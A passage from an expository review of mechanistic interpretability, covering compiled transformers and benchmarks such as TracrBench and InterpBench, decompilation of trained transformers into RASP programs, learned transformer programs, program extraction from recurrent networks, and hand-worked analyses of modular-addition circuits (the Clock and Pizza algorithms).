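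Apart from small numerical errors, the network matches its program at every step and in its output. Palumbo and colleagues require a translation between activations and symbols, which the labels on the residual stream provide.

### Compressing the variables

A compiled network is easy to read because each variable has its own entries in the residual stream, whereas a trained network may store features in superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream. They kept the compiled weights fixed and trained a single matrix that squeezes the stream into fewer entries whenever a layer writes to it and expands it whenever a layer reads from it. They trained the matrix to make the compressed network match the original's final output and the output of each layer.

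The 14 entries of the fraction program could be compressed into six with almost no loss of accuracy. In the eight-entry version, the three variables that the calculation needs (the input entry for "x", `is_x` and `frac_prevs`) mostly kept their own directions, although the first two overlapped because they hold nearly the same information. The entries for the other letters disappeared. The position entries, only one of which is active at a time, shared directions, as the toy models of Elhage and colleagues had suggested.

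The compressed network matched the original less closely for a second program, which sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, the program counts how many numbers in the list are no larger, then moves the number to the position given by that count. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (identical directions would give 1). The original stored each number's target position in categorical form, with one entry per position, whereas the compressed network seemed to store it as a single quantity.

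Lindner and colleagues call this a setback because the compiler's labels no longer describe the network exactly. How serious it is depends on what the explanation claims. A person working through the program on paper still gets the right answers, and "find each number's place, then move it there" may still be what the network does. Only the translation between the program and the activations has changed. But a researcher who didn't know the original program would have to discover the new translation, which compiling was supposed to make unnecessary.

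### Grading interpretability tools

Compiled transformers show that at least some transformers have hand-executable explanations. Researchers can therefore grade an interpretability tool by comparing its findings with the known program.

*TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 RASP programs and the transformers compiled from them, the largest of which has 2.7 million parameters. RASP is awkward to write. GPT-4-turbo, the best language model they tried, wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly in RASP (56 per cent), compared with 96 per cent in Python, so people had to write many of the programs in the collection. Thurnherr and Scheurer checked every compiled transformer against its program on 1,000 inputs of up to ten tokens, because the compiler, Tracr, does not convert every program correctly.

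Not all of these programs are easy to execute. Most use about six RASP operations, but the longest uses 43. For a ten-token input, a selector table has 100 cells, so a person needs at most roughly 100 steps per operation. At ten seconds a step, a typical program takes up to 100 minutes and the longest up to 12 hours.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, objected that Tracr's weights make a poor test because most are zero and no features are in superposition, which a tool could exploit to succeed. They trained new networks to carry out the same programs with more ordinary weights. Their method builds on interchange interventions, in which a researcher runs a network on one input but replaces some of its activations with those from another input. In the fraction program, replacing `is_x` for x a c x with its values for a a x a should change the output to 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4.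 They train the network to give this altered output when the same replacement is made in the part assigned to `is_x`.

The original version of this training allowed parts of the network with no assigned role to contribute to the output. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by also intervening on those parts and penalising any change in the output. InterpBench contains 86 networks, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the Mary-and-John circuit.

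They used 16 of the networks to compare tools that search for circuits. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which intervenes on a network's connections to find which ones matter, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, which uses training to find parts that can be switched off. Earlier comparisons had found the two about equally good, but mostly on circuits that people had identified by hand, possibly wrongly. Edge attribution patching, which estimates each connection's importance from gradients (how much the output responds to tiny changes), did badly. A refined version that uses integrated gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

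The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues trained the networks. They found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every intervention test. Small gradients could explain why two gradient-based tools did poorly. The researchers also suggest that the known circuits may not be entirely correct, because parts outside the circuit affected the output when they replaced activations with zeros. But they note that this method, zero ablation, is widely considered unreliable.

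Even with a perfect score, these tools would return a list of parts and connections rather than a procedure someone could execute, and someone would still have to work out what each part computes. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used known programs to test something closer to the algorithm. They wrote six RASP programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two detect duplicates by counting. They used the InterpBench method to make 100 variants of each, all at least 96 per cent accurate.

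All six programs give the same answers, so executing them by hand cannot show which one a network uses. Sun and Toneva's measure could, because it compares the networks' internal representations. It gave high scores to networks that shared a program. Pairs of networks with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01.

### Do trained networks use such programs?

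A tool that works on compiled networks may fail on trained ones, and most researchers in this area say so. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar". Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend their collection for testing tools but not for developing them. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the same warning.

Researchers agree less on what a tool's failure on compiled transformers shows. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that a tool able to interpret trained transformers should also work on the simpler compiled ones, so failure counts against it. Lindner and colleagues allow that a tool might depend on a property that only trained networks have. The small gradients in InterpBench may be an example, so a tool's failure there is weaker evidence than it looks.

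Whether training produces such programs at all matters more for hand execution. Weiss and colleagues compared some of their programs with what transformers learned from examples. On a counting task, the trained network's attention closely matched the program's selector. On reversing a string, one head matched perfectly, but another seemed to compute the string's length differently. On sorting, the network appeared to use another method. The RASP program needs two layers, but networks with one layer did almost as well (99.0 per cent against 99.8), apparently by counting how often each symbol occurs and writing out the symbols in order. A person could follow that method just as easily, so the network's behaviour still had a short explanation, although it wasn't the researchers' program.

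Outside the range of the training examples, the differences are larger. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained small transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, to swap the two letters, and to reverse the string. Each task has a RASP program of two or three lines that works at any length. After training on strings of 31 to 40 letters, the networks failed almost completely on longer ones. When copying or swapping, they usually began correctly but stopped too early. When reversing, they went wrong from the start, although these networks had only one layer and the RASP program for reversal needs two. "Copy the string" therefore explains a copying network almost perfectly at the trained lengths but is false for longer strings.

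Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, studied two known programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One program works from left to right, one position per layer, and reverses its answer at every 1. For 1, 0, 1, the running answers are odd, odd, even. The other program counts all the 1s at once and looks up whether the total is even. Reduced to what the training examples require, the first program has 7 rules and works on strings of any length. The second has 31 because it needs entries for each total in the training examples, and it has none for other totals.

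Trained transformers behaved like the second program. After training on strings of up to 20 digits, they handled some longer strings but failed on strings with more 1s than any they had seen. This counts against one form of the idea, proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), that training favours the simplest RASP program that fits the examples. Shaw and colleagues suggest that the number of layers mattered more here than the number of rules.

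People can carry out both parity programs, but someone who assumed the network had learned the obvious one would predict correct answers on the strings where the network fails. An explanation therefore has to specify which entries are missing from the table. Shaw and colleagues observed only the networks' behaviour, so the match with the counting program does not show that the networks count.

Training can produce the intended program if the network is also taught how the program works internally, which ordinary language models are not. When Weiss and colleagues also rewarded networks for matching the program's attention patterns, the networks learned similar patterns and solved the tasks more than 99 per cent of the time. Shaw and colleagues trained a network's MLPs on a record of every intermediate step, which was enough for the 7-rule parity program to work on all the lengths they tested.

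### Larger and more realistic compiled models

One reply to these objections is to make compiled networks more like trained ones, as InterpBench partly does. Its networks' weights are distributed similarly to those of normally trained networks, and ACDC's results on them correlate better with its results on trained networks than its results on Tracr's networks do. But the InterpBench networks are still very small, and each performs a single task. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) had to add cases to InterpBench for its experiments, and reports that there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers.

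Newer compilers also handle larger programs. Tracr's lookup tables need an entry for every combination of values, so a table that recognises 1,000 five-letter words would have nearly 12 million entries. The compiler in *ALTA* needs only one rule per word, and it allows loops by reusing the same layer. Shaw and colleagues used it to compile a complete solution to SCAN, a benchmark in which commands such as "jump twice" are translated into sequences of actions. The compiled network is always right but can need 512 layers. Networks they trained on the same task, with up to 256 layers each for reading the command and writing the actions, did poorly on the hardest test sets.

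In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile a different language, made of if-then rules, into a modified transformer. Their network can infer a pattern from one example and apply it to new symbols, as language models often do. They describe the network as fully interpretable by construction, but leave open how trained models do this.

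Other researchers put known programs into already trained models. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, trained a language model to implement three RASP algorithms. They could then decode the programs' variables from part of its residual stream. Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, calculated the weights directly, without training, for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Tracr can't do this for such models because it assumes a transformer without the normalization step that modern models use. That step multiplies all the values at a position by a factor the compiler cannot calculate in advance. Sah therefore stores a fixed reference value beside each variable. Normalization rescales both equally, so their ratio stays the same.

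The added circuits perform addition, subtraction and multiplication. On 1,200 six-digit problems, one model answered 99.17 per cent correctly and the other answered all of them correctly. With conventional fine-tuning on 12,800 examples instead, the models scored only 42 and 62 per cent. Each model with the added circuits now contains a calculation whose steps are known exactly, alongside billions of trained weights that remain unexplained. The circuits do not show how a model does arithmetic it has learned from text.

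Compiling also does not guarantee that a person can execute the source program by hand. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) uses a language model as its source. Someone explaining the resulting network would know exactly what it was compiled from, but might still have nothing short enough to work through on paper.

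## Recovering short programs from trained transformers

Tracr calculates weights from a program, while decompilation looks for a program that describes a trained network's weights, without the researcher knowing in advance whether a short one exists. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence so far that trained transformers sometimes have a short program. They trained small transformers of GPT-2's design on simple tasks, such as sorting a list or finding the most frequent letter in a string. They then rewrote each network as a very long program and deleted as much of it as they could while keeping most of the network's answers.

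### An exact translation

The programs are in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), a dialect of RASP. Each one starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which record the symbol and the position number at every place in the input. Both are vectors with a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Four operations build everything else:

- `select` gives a score to each pair of positions. For a position $i$ and an earlier position $s$, the score is $v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$, where $v_q$ and $v_k$ are two variables and $A$ is a matrix written into the program. When both vectors contain a single 1, the score is just one entry of $A$, so the matrix works as a lookup table.
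- `aggregate` adds up the scores from one or more selectors, turns them into shares with softmax and takes a weighted average.
- `element_wise_op` stands for an MLP, as in RASP.
- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce logits.

Unlike ordinary RASP, D-RASP keeps the graded shares that real attention heads produce, which is why Huang and colleagues needed a new dialect.

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Multiplying this sum by a head's weights gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding the results, so the translation can give each term its own variable. In the first layer the terms are the token and the position, so each head needs four selectors, one for each ordered pair of these variables. The head then averages both variables, which creates two new ones for the next layer to read.

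Layer normalization gets in the way. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the terms at once. Huang and colleagues assume that they can replace the division with multiplication by a constant, $\gamma'$:

$$\frac{x-\bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\epsilon}}\,\gamma+\beta \;\Rightarrow\; (x-\bar{x})\,\gamma'+\beta$$

They prove that if this replacement changes nothing, the D-RASP program computes exactly the same function as the network. For a real network the assumption holds only approximately, so they train the constants and check whether the network still gives the same answers. If it doesn't, decompilation usually stops.

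The exact program becomes far too long to read as layers are added. A network with one layer of four heads becomes 56 lines, and one with four such layers becomes 16,201,616. The number of variables grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer, each of the four heads makes 2,000 × 2,000 comparisons between variables, and those comparisons alone take 16 million lines.

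### Pruning and primitives

To shorten a program, Huang and colleagues attach an adjustable gate to each connection. Training pushes the gates shut but penalises any change in the network's output probabilities. A shut gate ablates a variable by replacing it with a constant, and training chooses the constant that changes the output least. The pruning starts with connections between whole heads and MLPs and only later separates the individual paths, which avoids writing out all 16 million lines. Where possible, the method also splits each MLP into functions of a single variable.

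The remaining matrices and functions still contain many learned numbers, so Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix or function with a primitive, a simple ready-made version from a library. For example, the identity matrix represents "the two symbols are the same", and a shifted identity matrix represents "one position earlier". A function called "harden" sets the largest entry of a vector to 1 and the rest to 0. If no primitive works for a matrix, they train its entries towards zero and whole numbers. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the MLP functions, and the rest remained specific to the network.

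Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the program and the network agree at every output position. Huang and colleagues count decompilation as successful if some pruned program reaches 90 per cent, and then keep the shortest such program. They say they chose this threshold by common sense.

### Where decompilation succeeded

Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They chose this set-up because of a conjecture that a transformer will show length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training, if its task has a short RASP program. Earlier work had compared tasks that have short programs with tasks on which networks generalise, but had not shown that the networks run such programs.

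| Kind of task | Tasks | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, network generalised | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic, network did not | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language, network generalised | 14 | 9 |
| Formal language, network did not | 3 | 0 |

The three failed algorithmic tasks were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, and in the formal language tasks the network had to predict every symbol that could come next.

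The table covers the network that generalised best on each task. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with different random seeds on each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks. Across these 80 networks, generalising and yielding a program were less closely linked. 56 networks generalised and 56 yielded programs, but the two groups only partly overlapped. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded programs. For one version of a majority task, none generalised well enough to count, yet two yielded programs.

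A failed decompilation is weak evidence that no short explanation exists. In all five languages where decompilation failed even though the network generalised, the cause was that the network needed its original layer normalization. One of these languages consists of correctly nested brackets at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and the program for depth four compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is below four, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is zero. Changing "four" to "three" gives a procedure that anyone could follow for the failed case. This procedure would match the network almost perfectly, since the network made almost no errors at any length, but nobody knows whether the network works that way.

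Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to decompile networks that didn't generalise to the networks themselves, which probably rely on heuristics that have no short program. They tested this on six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens and poor on much longer inputs. When a program had to match only up to 50 tokens, they could decompile three of the six, so the obstacle for those three was the range of inputs. But the resulting programs couldn't explain why the networks fail on longer inputs, because the programs no longer match the networks there.

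The results partly support the conjecture, since many networks that generalise contain short programs. They don't establish that the networks generalise because of those programs.

### The most frequent letter, by hand

The 56 lines and the 16,201,616 lines both shrank to essentially the same three:

1. Average the token vectors of all positions so far, with equal weight.
2. Use each letter's share as its logit, and ignore the marker tokens.
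3. Apply softmax.

The string b a b c b a, with a start marker before it and a separator after it, has eight tokens, so the average is 3/8 for b, 2/8 for a, and 1/8 each for c and the two markers. The library's identity matrix multiplies these values by 10,000, which makes the logits 3,750 for b, 2,500 for a, and 1,250 for each of the others. Softmax then gives b almost all of the probability, so the answer is "b".

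A person can skip the division, the multiplication and the softmax, because none of them changes which letter scores highest. That leaves eight steps, six tally marks and two comparisons, which take 80 seconds at ten seconds a step. A string of 25 letters takes at most 49 steps, within the illustrative limit of 50, and a string of 150 takes at most 175, or about half an hour. The program gives tied letters equal scores, so breaking ties requires an extra rule.

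This is the clearest case of a hand-executable explanation extracted from an ordinarily trained transformer. The program matches the one-layer network on 99 per cent of inputs and the four-layer network on nearly all. Ten networks with different seeds all gave the same program, even though pruning left them with seven different sets of connections. The program does the task slightly better than the one-layer network, which is right on 98.4 per cent of the longest strings. So many of their disagreements are probably the network's mistakes, which the program doesn't explain.

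### Sorting, with a table left in

The sorting program has five lines. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, the network writes 4, 9, 10, 15 and an end marker, one token at a time. For each new token, the program works as follows:

1. Score every position so far by looking up its token and the current token in a learned matrix.
2. Average the token vectors, using the softmax of those scores.
3. Apply a learned function to the average.
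4. Use the result as the logits.
5. Apply softmax.

The matrix has its largest entries where the other number is slightly larger than the current one. When the current token is 4, most of the weight goes to 9, and the learned function clearly selects 9. At the separator, the smallest number gets the most weight. No number is larger than 15, so at 15 the weight spreads out and the function selects the end marker. Huang and colleagues worked this out by examining the matrix and the function's outputs on twelve sample inputs.

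Their reading gives a procedure that anyone could carry out: write the smallest number, keep writing the next larger one, and stop when there is none. The program is much harder to execute by hand. Its vocabulary has 150 numbers, so the matrix has at least 22,500 entries, which fill 45 pages at 500 to a page. The person also needs the weights of the learned function. Sorting the four numbers requires calculating 40 scores, 40 exponentials and 40 shares, which takes 20 minutes, not counting line 3. For 50 numbers, the same three operations take about 33 hours.

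The simple procedure also predicts the network's outputs better than the extracted program, which matches the network on 95 per cent of inputs, and on 90 per cent after the final simplification. The network sorts at least 97.8 per cent of lists correctly in each range of lengths, so any procedure that always sorts correctly must agree with it at least that often. This includes methods the network presumably doesn't use, such as the counting method of the RASP sorting program. So the evidence that the network looks for the next larger number comes from the matrix rather than from this agreement.

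### Lines and steps

Huang and colleagues measure a program's size in lines, which is a poor measure of the work needed to run it. Their program for copying strings without repeated pairs has nine lines, but one of its variables has an entry for every possible combination of three symbols. With 16 symbols, that is 4,096 entries, and the matrix that compares two such variables has over 16 million. In their short interpretation, the program finds where the last two symbols occurred together before and copies the symbol that came next.

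A single `select` can also require scoring every pair of positions. With 150 tokens there are 11,325 pairs, since each position attends only to itself and earlier ones. Scoring them by hand at ten seconds a pair takes over 31 hours. If only the last position's output matters, as in the majority tasks, 150 scores are enough.

Primitives can remove most of this work without reducing the number of lines. The program for copying a string of distinct symbols has two selectors. The first records the symbol before each position, and the second finds the position whose recorded symbol equals the current one. Primitives replaced their matrices with the rules "one position earlier" and "the same symbol", so there is no table to consult. To continue 14, 23, 6, 9, separator, 14, a person looks for the symbol that followed 14 and writes 23. The separate limits on paper and steps reflect this reduction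 in work, but the line count does not.

### What a 90 per cent match leaves out

The threshold is stricter for long answers, because one wrong token makes the whole answer a mismatch. If errors were independent, a 90 per cent match on answers of 100 tokens would require agreement on about 99.9 per cent of tokens. For a one-token answer, such as the most frequent letter, the threshold allows one mismatch in ten.

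Some programs also lose accuracy when primitives replace their matrices. In one task, the input interleaves three strings of bits, and the network must output the more common bit in each. The pruned program for a two-layer network matched the network on 92 per cent of inputs, but the version with primitives matched it on only 80 per cent. For one counting network, the match fell from 94 to 86 per cent. In both cases, the pruned program passed the threshold, but the more readable version with primitives would fail it. On average, though, the final programs match the networks as well as the pruned ones do, or slightly better.

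When an explanation matches the network on 90 per cent of inputs, how much it misses depends on which inputs make up the other 10 per cent. Scattered mismatches would matter little, but if they all involved one kind of input, the network might have a second mechanism for it that pruning had deleted. The match rate on random inputs can't distinguish these cases, and it barely tests kinds of input that are rare in random samples.

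### Networks built to be readable

One way to avoid mismatches is to train a network that converts exactly into a program. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that its residual stream holds separate named variables. Each categorical attention head reads one variable each for its query, key and value, matches queries to keys by a fixed rule, and copies the value from a single position. Training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually sharpens each mixture until only one choice remains. The trained model then converts directly into Python. In the smallest example, one head copies the previous token to each position, and a second uses these copies to find the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the current letter.

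The Python program and the final network always agree, but the restrictions can make the network worse at its task. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks on nine tasks. The best ones sorted every example in the test sample correctly. On addition, they got 75 per cent of output tokens right but only 2.7 per cent of complete answers. In another addition run, a network that was still using mixtures got 90.5 per cent of complete answers right, while the program extracted from the same point in training got 14.2 per cent. Better training data later raised accuracy on addition to 76.3 per cent.

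Exact agreement also lets a reader trace errors. One program had to label each number in a list with how often it occurs, and it scored 100 per cent on the test sample. Given seven 4s, it answered "six" every time. Lee and colleagues followed the code and found that it counts to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers stops at six because no training example had needed a seven. They then ran a second network of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs, and it failed on 42. A random test would almost certainly miss failures this rare, but a person working through the program with seven 4s would notice at once that seven was missing from the list of answers.

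Tracing is less informative when a program chooses its output by adding up learned weights. Another program was supposed to list the numbers in 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 from most to least frequent, but it wrote 4, 4, 1 instead of 4, 3, 1. For second place, 3 led 4 by 15.894 to 15.797 before the program included its count of the 4s. That count was correct, but its learned weights took 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4. A person can do this arithmetic and reach the same wrong answer. Lee and colleagues say that such traces explain particular answers but do not recover the whole ranking algorithm.

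### Programs from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a hidden state, a list of numbers, from each step to the next. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), a method for extracting Python programs from such networks. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. It then simplifies the weights, groups the hidden states into clusters and labels the clusters with bits or whole numbers. This turns the network into a table of transitions, and MIPS looks for short formulas that describe the table.

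MIPS produced fully correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which was given example inputs and outputs instead of a network, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. One of the extracted programs adds binary numbers using the method that children learn for decimal numbers. At each position it adds the two digits and the carry, writes 1 if the total is odd, and carries 1 if the total is more than one. MIPS failed when the hidden states were too noisy to label or when the network stored information as continuous quantities.

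Two MIPS programs for adding up the last five numbers show that line count is a poor measure of how easy a program is to follow. They have the same number of lines and the same five variables. In the version whose weights MIPS did not fully simplify, the variables start at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0, and processing each new number takes 16 additions and subtractions. In the fully simplified version, the variables hold the last five numbers, and each step takes four additions. Both give the right answers, but only the second is easy to recognise as a sum of five numbers.

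*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to transformers. Its Discrete Transformer stores single numbers in the residual stream. Attention heads only fetch numbers from other positions, and each small MLP combines at most a few numbers, usually two. A search program finds a formula for each MLP. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. The extracted programs got 67 per cent of answers right on binary division by three and 2 per cent on simulating motion in a magnetic field. The method also produced accurate programs for five tasks with continuous quantities, which MIPS can't handle.

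One of these programs decides whether two neighbouring bits differ. Its main line computes

$$V_3 = (x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41)\times 3.57 - 0.61$$

and its output is $-0.56\,V_3 + 0.17\,x_t + 0.17\,x_{t-1}$, after combining two terms that fetch the same bit. For two 1s, $V_3$ is 0.63 and the output is −0.01, which rounds to 0. For a 1 after a 0, the output is 0.995, which rounds to 1. Algebra software reduces the whole program to $x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$, and a person could simply write 1 when the bits differ. The length of the raw code mostly reflects the size of the network: programs for adding the last two numbers ranged from 22 to 108 lines. For the largest network on which Zhang and colleagues tried it, a penalty on unnecessary output weights cut the program from 78 lines to 22.

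### Learning to decompile

In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a transformer to recover RASP programs from the weights of their compiled models. For training data, they generated about 533,000 random programs and compiled them with Tracr. On 1,000 new examples, the transformer reproduced 26 per cent of the programs exactly, and 73 per cent of its outputs computed the same function as the original.

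These figures don't carry over to ordinary networks, whose weights are much less orderly than those of compiled ones. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles. At that ratio, a decompiler for GPT-2 small would have over 100 billion parameters. Thurnherr and Riesen also doubt that the output is human-readable, saying that a person can need some minutes to work out what a program of only 5 to 12 lines does. Such a program might still be easy to execute by hand, since a person can follow each line without knowing what the whole program is for.

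### Whole language models

None of these methods has produced a program for a whole language model, and Huang and colleagues think a simple one is unlikely to exist. Their networks each learned one task with a clear rule, but a language model learns from extremely varied text that draws on both grammar and knowledge of the world, and they see no reason to expect a short program for all of it. By their formula, the exact translation of GPT-2 small would have about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out the full program, but it helps only if most of the lines are unnecessary.

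Parts of a language model may also have short programs. Other researchers have found induction heads in real language models. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, as the extracted program for copying distinct symbols does. A language model might contain similar programs for other narrow tasks. Huang and colleagues leave testing this to future work, and their method would first have to find the part of the model that handles the task.

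## Circuit analyses: which ones give a procedure a person can follow

Decompilation tries to turn a whole network into a program, and nobody has managed that for a language model. In circuit analysis, researchers start from a single behaviour, find the parts of the network that produce it, and then try to determine what those parts compute. They usually publish a diagram with some prose, and occasionally a formula. Some of these accounts let a person work out the network's answer to a new input, while others only name the parts.

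### Modular addition

The most complete account is of a network that does modular addition, in which sums wrap around at a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Such networks first memorise their training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. To find out why, Nanda and colleagues needed to know how the fully trained network adds.

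The network places the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ evenly around a circle, where $p$ is the modulus, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. To add $a$ and $b$, it gives every candidate answer $c$ a score:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_{k} \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

The output is the candidate with the highest score. Each score is a sum of cosines, one for each of a few whole numbers $k$, called frequencies. At frequency $k$, each number sits $k/p$ of a full turn beyond the one before it. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, because $a+b-c$ is then 0 or a multiple of $p$.

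Take $p = 7$, $a = 5$ and $b = 4$. The ordinary sum is 9, so the answer should be 2. With frequencies 1 and 2, the scores are:

| Candidate $c$ | Cosine for $k=1$ | Cosine for $k=2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

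With the first frequency alone, 2 scores highest, but by only 0.38. Adding the second lowers the scores of the closest wrong answers, 1 and 3, and widens the lead to 1.60. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answers score 2.59.

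Five cosines for each of 113 candidates make 565 in total. A person with a printed cosine table has to work out 565 angles, look up their cosines, add the cosines in groups of five and find the largest total. That is 1,694 steps, or 4.7 hours at ten seconds a step. Doing the sum directly, by adding the two numbers and subtracting 113 if necessary, takes about half a minute.

Anyone who follows the formula also has to do the ordinary addition, since $a+b$ appears in it. The network never adds the two numbers. It looks up a cosine and a sine for each and combines them with a rule from school trigonometry, where $w = 2\pi k/p$:

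$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A similar rule gives the sine. For $k=1$ in the small example, 5 is the point (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is (−0.90, −0.43). The two rules give (−0.22, 0.97), the point for 2. The network then multiplies these coordinates by those of each candidate and adds the products. Following this procedure by hand for $p = 113$ takes 3,439 steps, about nine and a half hours.

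This is an absurd way to add, but it describes the network better than the half-minute method does. Both methods predict the answers about equally well, because the network is almost always right, so the evidence for this one comes from inside the network. The network's vectors for the 113 numbers have sizeable components at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and its later parts use five of those. Of the 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these neurons' values with the matching formulas, accuracy did not change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits seriously harmed performance, while removing everything else cut the network's loss, a measure of its error, by 70 per cent.

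A person can use the published formula to compute the answer to any of the 12,769 possible sums. Computing the network's probabilities is harder, because the network doesn't weight its five frequencies equally, and even with fitted weights the formula accounts for only 95 per cent of the variation in the logits. In addition, 79 of the network's neurons have no comparably simple description.

How long the procedure takes also depends on the network. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers but every available frequency in one-layer networks without attention. For a modulus of 113, the networks without attention would use 56 frequencies, and the procedure would require 6,328 cosines.

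Finding a procedure can depend on how the analyst labels the numbers. Earlier researchers reported that transformers trained on modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the labelling. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 4 is the fourth power and 5 is the fifth. A person can multiply 4 by 5 by adding their positions in this list, which are also 4 and 5, wrapping around at 6 to get 3, and taking the third power, which is 6. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 20 divided by 7 leaves 6. When the analyst labels each number by its position in the list, the network's multiplication becomes the same addition around a circle.

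### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues named the method above the Clock and found an alternative, the Pizza. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the Clock. The other used the Pizza because its attention shares were fixed, which left it no easy way to multiply its two inputs. According to *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), the Clock needs products of the two numbers' vectors, while the Pizza starts from their sum.

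The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers. In the small example this is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies inside the circle at 231 degrees, half of the combined angle of 463 degrees. The network then in effect doubles the angle, which requires only absolute values, and MLPs compute those easily. The score at each frequency becomes

$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{p}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{p}\right)$$

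The second factor is the Clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two inputs are, and shrinks towards zero when they lie on opposite sides of the circle, because the halfway point is then near the centre. With $p=7$ and one frequency:

| Sum | Method | Right answer | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | Clock | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 5 + 4 | Pizza | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 5 + 2 | Clock | 1.00 | 0.62 |
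| 5 + 2 | Pizza | 0.22 | 0.14 |

A person can carry out either procedure, and both give 2 for the first sum and 0 for the second. Since their answers always match, researchers can tell which one a network uses by comparing scores (logits) instead. Zhong and colleagues noticed that in the network with fixed attention, the right answer's score depended on the difference between the inputs. They then reduced the network to one of its circles at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the resulting logits, against about 75 per cent for the Clock.

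Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might have accepted 75 per cent as a decent fit with some noise. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that on artificial scores generated by either method, the other method's formula still explains 81 per cent of the variation. The 95 per cent reported by Nanda and colleagues is well above that, but a lower figure would not have settled which method the network used.

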